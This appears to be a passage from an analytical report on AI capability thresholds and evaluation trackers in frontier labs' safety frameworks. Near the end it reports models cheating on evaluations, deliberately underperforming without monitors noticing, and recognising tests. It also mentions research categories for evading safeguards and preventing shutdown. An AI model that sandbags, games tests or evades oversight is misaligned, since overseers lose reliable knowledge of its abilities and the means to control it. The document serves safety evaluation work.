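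Anthropic used to require stronger safeguards for models that reached a threshold for autonomous replication. In October 2024 it changed this threshold to a checkpoint that prompted further testing, because it had decided that replication at the level it first considered didn't call for those safeguards. It also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between its models and a threshold, since the science of evaluation couldn't support a precise number. The calculation above needs such a number, so its results are better used as planning dates than as safety guarantees.

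Crossing the research threshold doesn't automatically stop development. Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all competitors at that level have strong safeguards that it hasn't matched. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* restricts the deployment of models that reach its High level, and at the Critical level the restrictions extend to models still in development. OpenAI last made major changes to the framework in April 2025 and still described it as the foundation of its approach in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company added research categories for whether a model can conceal its abilities, evade safeguards, replicate itself or prevent a shutdown.

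Google DeepMind's framework follows much the same reasoning as the calculation above. The company committed to running early-warning tests often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2024). Version 2.0 of the framework added an "alert threshold" for these tests and two levels of instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out indirect means to a goal, which could include avoiding oversight. Automated monitoring was the safeguard at the lower level but would no longer be enough at the higher one. Instrumental reasoning is closer to planning than anything in Anthropic's thresholds.

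The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is 3.1 (2026). According to the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it merges the misalignment and machine learning research domains and adds Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. The reviewer considers it an improvement but objects that it still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

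### A threshold that was hard to read

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's research threshold by July 15. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

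On November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the first was about a single model and the second was about the trend. Counting expectations was sensible, since benchmark results appear only after the research that produced them. But Anthropic hasn't published its forecasts, so outsiders can't check the decision.

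METR's interval for October, from 1.3 to 3, is too wide to show whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of two. Anyone who sets a threshold should decide in advance which end of the interval to compare with it. Using the upper end makes a missed alarm less likely, while using the lower end prevents most false alarms.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and that doubling overall progress takes a much larger speed-up of the researchers. An example in Anthropic's policy helps show why. In it, computing power and better algorithms each normally contribute a threefold improvement a year, or ninefold together. Doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold improvement a year. If computing power still contributes threefold, algorithms have to contribute 27-fold, which is three times their normal rate because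 27 is 3³.

Cotra then assumes that researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms. The speed-up in labor must therefore be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about ninefold. Under the same assumptions, a fourfold speed-up in labor would double algorithmic progress but raise overall progress only 1.5 times. Setting the threshold at a fourfold labor speed-up would give an earlier warning, if anyone could measure that speed-up reliably.

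Staff reports are a weak way to measure whether AI tools speed up work. In a trial described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025), experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, though they believed the tools made them faster. Today's tools are far better than the early-2025 ones in the trial, but there is no reason to think people have become much better at judging their own speed.

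### Precursory capabilities and the objections to triggers

Thresholds on outcomes such as research speed tend to give late warnings, so some policy researchers want triggers based on precursor skills instead. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, call these "precursory capabilities". They adapted the idea from event-tree analysis in nuclear safety, which traces how a sequence of events could lead to an accident. In one of their examples, a thief must open a vault's door to take its contents, so learning to open the door would be a sensible trigger.

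*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) develops this into a policy. Standards bodies would agree on a list of precursory capabilities and update it regularly, and companies would treat these capabilities as "penultimate redlines". The paper includes an illustration for scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goals. A shared list would let regulators compare companies that now define their levels differently, and would make it harder for a company to change a definition as its models came close to meeting it.

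The proposal depends on each skill being necessary. A chatbot that lacks one skill may still reach the same result another way, such as with someone's help, so the triggers also need to cover those other routes. Even a complete list wouldn't show how many triggers should cause alarm. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) notes that existing studies haven't established which combination of warning signs indicates approaching loss of control rather than isolated failures in particular tests.

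Other critics doubt that companies will respond properly to their own triggers. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organizations helped test GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. It argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the company has a commercial interest in the answer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI hadn't specified how it would respond at the Critical level.

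That gap became less theoretical when OpenAI, after rating GPT-5.6 Sol only High, announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. A company in that position has to design its response after the warning has come.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to take precautions if a model is obviously risky without crossing one. That may often produce reasonable decisions, but outsiders can't predict them from the policy. Anthropic has revised its research threshold several times in 2026 and acknowledges it has been hard to define. Publishing the result under both the old and new definitions would show whether a revision changed the result.

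### A small tracker

A tracker can be fairly small. The design below has five tests and assumes fixed token budgets and several attempts per task.

| Test | What to run and record | How often | When to retire it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh decomposition | Success on 400 long simulator goals, with no worked examples and a quarter of the goals new each time | Every new frontier model | A goal once it becomes public; the set once the best model passes 90% |
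| Obfuscated planning | The plan length that a model solves half the time, on generated problems with random names | Every new frontier model | A domain once models solve the longest problems that fit the token budget |
| Execution only | The number of steps completed with 80% probability when the prompt supplies the plan and all the facts | Every new frontier model | Once the token budget, rather than errors, ends most runs |
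| Agent series | Time horizons at two token budgets, plus open-ended tasks that experts score | Every three months and after each major new scaffold | Once the top of the 95% interval is more than five times the bottom |
| Scarcest dangerous skill | Success at gaining and keeping access to actively defended machines | Before internal use of each new model and every three months | Once agents succeed half the time, or another skill becomes scarcer |

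The decomposition test needs many goals because small samples hide real changes. If two models each pass about half of 100 goals, their pass rates have to differ by about 14 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 400 goals, they have to differ by seven points.

METR's data allow a rough check of the rule for retiring the agent series. The top of the interval was 4.1 times the bottom for GPT-5 and 12.5 times for Claude Opus 4.6. The rule would have retired the task set in February 2026, three months before METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The limit was hard to avoid because most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). Testers should begin building the next set well before the current one reaches its limit.

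The test of the dangerous skill is the only one where having to retire it because agents pass too often is itself a warning. If agents can break into defended machines half the time, whoever runs the models needs to improve safeguards before the tester moves to a harder test. Every six months, the tester should also compare the other skills that replication requires, in case a different one has become the main obstacle.

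### When the tests disagree

If the planning scores are high and the execution score is low, as with Auto-GPT in 2023, the agents aren't yet dangerous over long tasks, but they could improve very quickly. Suppose a model writes a sound plan 95% of the time and gets 99.5% of steps right. It would complete a 500-step task about 8% of the time. Raising step accuracy to 99.9% would increase this to 58% with no improvement in planning. The right response is to test execution more often and to try scaffolds that reduce errors, such as the voting system that solved the million-step puzzle. If a scaffold raises the execution score, the warning should be based on the higher score.

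If planning and execution are both high but judgment is low, the result is close to the situation in November 2026, when METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and thought that understanding them fully would take much more work.

An agent's poor judgment is some reassurance about harms that would require it to choose its own strategy for months. It is much less reassuring about cyberattacks, where the agent can see whether it got in. People can also supply the judgment, as Anthropic's researchers still did while the company's progress roughly doubled. A forecaster should therefore warn about harms with quick feedback even when the agent's judgment is poor, and keep watching open-ended tasks for signs of the other harms.

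A third possibility is that a new scaffold suddenly triples the time horizon, while the chatbot test results stay the same because the model hasn't changed. On the fast trend, a tripling shortens the warning time by almost six months. The tester should run several older models in the new scaffold. If their horizons also triple, the earlier results were all too low and the growth rate may be unaffected, so every forecast date should be almost six months earlier. If only the newest model improves, it may have an ability that older models lack, and the growth rate needs a new estimate too.

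The tripling also means that a company can't assume a model it approved in March is still below the threshold in June, because anyone with access may be able to run it in the better scaffold.

### False alarms and missed ones

Even a good tracker will raise some false alarms. If each of five tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm every quarter, and the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring two tests to agree would prevent most of these, but would also delay some real warnings. Responding in stages is better. One alarm could lead to a repeat test within two weeks and closer monitoring, and a confirmed alarm could lead to restrictions on use.

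How much confirmation to require before pausing depends on the harm from a pause compared with the harm from a missed alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause does one unit of harm, a missed alarm does 50, and pausing would prevent half of that 50. Pausing is worth it if the chance that the alarm is real is above 1/25, or 4%. When the harms are this unequal, requiring an alarm to be probably real before pausing sets the threshold too high.

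Some false alarms come from tests that are easier than the work they represent, as Naam argued about benchmark horizons. In 2025 METR ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks, and the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. Reviewing a sample of successful runs by hand is the simplest protection.

Missed alarms are harder to study because nobody notices them at the time. Anthropic said in November that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterward. Saturated tests may have contributed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research automation had reached their limit by August.

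Weak elicitation can also cause a missed alarm. Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. A tracker can estimate this risk directly by giving a second team a month and a larger budget to beat the first team's score. If the second team finds a horizon twice as long, the first result was half what it should have been, and the threshold should be lower until the testers improve.

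More effort may not help if the model is underperforming on purpose. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model. METR concluded that GPT-5 probably wasn't hiding its abilities, and caught it cheating many times. That method has become less reliable, since GPT-6 Astra could underperform on instruction without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

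If a model plans complicated software projects for customers but fails simpler ones in a test, the test result is suspect. Testers can then briefly train a copy of the model on solved examples and see whether its score jumps. A jump suggests but doesn't prove that the test understated the model's ability, because the model may just have learned what scores well on the test, as probably happened with WorFBench.

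Training to the test causes the opposite error, making the score rise faster than the ability. This can happen without cheating, because developers also target whole fields, as Epoch AI notes they do with programming and mathematics. The tracker can detect this by keeping a public and a secret version of each test, with goals drawn at random from the same pool. If the public score rises by 20 points and the secret score by five, the forecaster should use the five-point rise. If both rise by 20 but agents do no better on real requests, developers have probably trained for that kind of task, and replacing the individual goals won't be enough.
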